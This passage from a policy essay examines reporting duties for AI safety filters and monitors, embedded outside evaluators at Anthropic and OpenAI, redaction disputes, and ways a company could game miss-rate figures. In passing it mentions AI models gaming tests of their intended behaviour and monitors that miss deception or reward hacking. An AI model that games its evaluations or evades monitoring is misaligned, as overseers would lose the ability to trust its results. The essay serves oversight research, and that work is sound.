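| Digital Services Act | No | No express duty |
| EU code of practice | No | To the regulator, if the change undermines the case that the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Only if it changes the framework or comes with a new or substantially modified model |
| SB 315 | No | Much the same, but from 2028 an auditor may find a broken commitment |
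| STARD | Yes | No |

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outside organisations access to their internal systems. Apollo Research had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release, but many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. One such control is monitoring, which may not cover every place where the model runs. A test of the finished model can't reveal that a company has narrowed a monitor's scope.

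Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators examine it and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

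METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how these rights work in practice, though it covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than filters. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

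The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The redactions therefore prevented others from checking the reasoning behind METR's outside review of Anthropic's figures.

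OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. METR's task comes closest to sampling unflagged items. It will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

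Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for its staff to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses. The public report would therefore omit a weakened check on such a model, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive a complete version. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would help readers spot checks it was not allowed to examine.

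*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms, including that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

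OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

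The missing messages are important for finding out why a company weakened a check. The best evidence about Uber's brakes came from an internal email, and the best evidence about Meta's scam advertisements from internal documents. An assessor who sees only models, logs and test results might establish that misses rose after someone removed a check, but not whether they removed it to improve a figure.

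### Objections to the rules

A public notice that nobody is filtering threats would help people who want to send them. Companies can reasonably keep exact thresholds, filter rules and test questions secret, since attackers could use these to get past a working check. Miss rates for broad categories give away less, but a rate of 100% would show attackers that the check catches nothing in that category. A sensible compromise would be for the company to send the log entry to a regulator at once and publish it after repairing the check or after a fixed period such as 90 days, whichever comes first. Without the deadline, a company could keep the entry secret indefinitely by putting off the repair.

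Anthropic's redactions show the danger of letting a company alone decide what is too sensitive to publish. Some redactions may well have been justified, because details of how to speed up AI research could be valuable to a rival. A regulator bound to secrecy could read the full text and settle disputes over redactions.

Critics can also rightly object that nobody can count every miss, but readers can still learn whether a filter got worse if the company uses the same method before and after a change and publishes its margin of error. Comparing companies is harder because careful labellers will find more misses than careless ones, just as hospitals that scanned more patients found more blood clots. A regulator would therefore need to prescribe the method and have outsiders relabel some of the items.

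A company can also manipulate a pair of error rates. Suppose that after removing C, the company changes its rules so that the 80 threats a day C used to catch no longer count as harmful. That leaves 920 harmful items, of which the filter misses 120, so the company reports a miss rate of 13%, hardly worse than the original 12%. A fixed test set would reveal this as long as the company couldn't relabel it. Meta publishes a pair of this sort, precision and prevalence, and measures both against rules it can change.

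A developer could also target the fixed test set by training a filter on its items. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training simply taught its AI models to game tests of whether they behave as intended. Outsiders could keep part of the set secret and replace some items each year, running the old and new items together once so that the results remain comparable.

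Cotra's deeper worry about audits is that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. Filters are easier to audit, because an auditor can test a claimed miss rate for a defined kind of request, on a known version with known settings. Audits of filters could therefore begin before researchers agree on how to measure the larger risks. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has made the related point that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes.

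The strongest objection to a log is that it could discourage useful changes. A company that has to announce every removal may keep a bad filter to avoid bad publicity, and go on blocking harmless posts. Coverity's customers refused a better bug finder because it made a graph look worse, and a badly designed log could have the same effect. Listing repairs and new checks beside removals would help, as would reporting how many wrongful blocks each removal prevents. Publishing the criteria for removal in advance also gives an honest company some protection, since it can show that a removal met them.

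The rules shouldn't require companies to get permission before changing a check. If a new filter blocks thousands of ordinary users, the company needs to be able to turn it off that day and explain afterwards. The rules could also exempt tiny adjustments from logging. A regulator might require an entry only when a change alters the number of cases caught for some kind of harm by more than, say, 5%. But a company could then split a large change into many small ones, so the limit should apply to the total change over a quarter.

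### Have such rules changed what companies do?

There is little evidence so far on which reporting rules would protect safety checks. The clearest example is METR's review of a section on the danger of AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated version anticipated. Outside scrutiny therefore seems to have changed what Anthropic was going to tell the public, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic strengthened a check.

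Meta adjusted its filters in late 2025 after publishing a rise in violent content. One would hope for that response from a company that reports its misses, but Meta had its own estimates of that content and might have made the same change without publishing them. The study of blood tests at children's hospitals is mildly reassuring about the side effects of compulsory reporting, but those hospitals had to report infections, not cuts in testing.

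It is too early to judge the newer arrangements. Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December 2026, and Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. The effect of the Illinois audits will be hard to isolate even after they begin, because the same few developers operate in all three states and will probably run the same filters in each. A regulator could learn more by collecting miss rates for a year before any duty to publish them begins, then comparing them with later rates.
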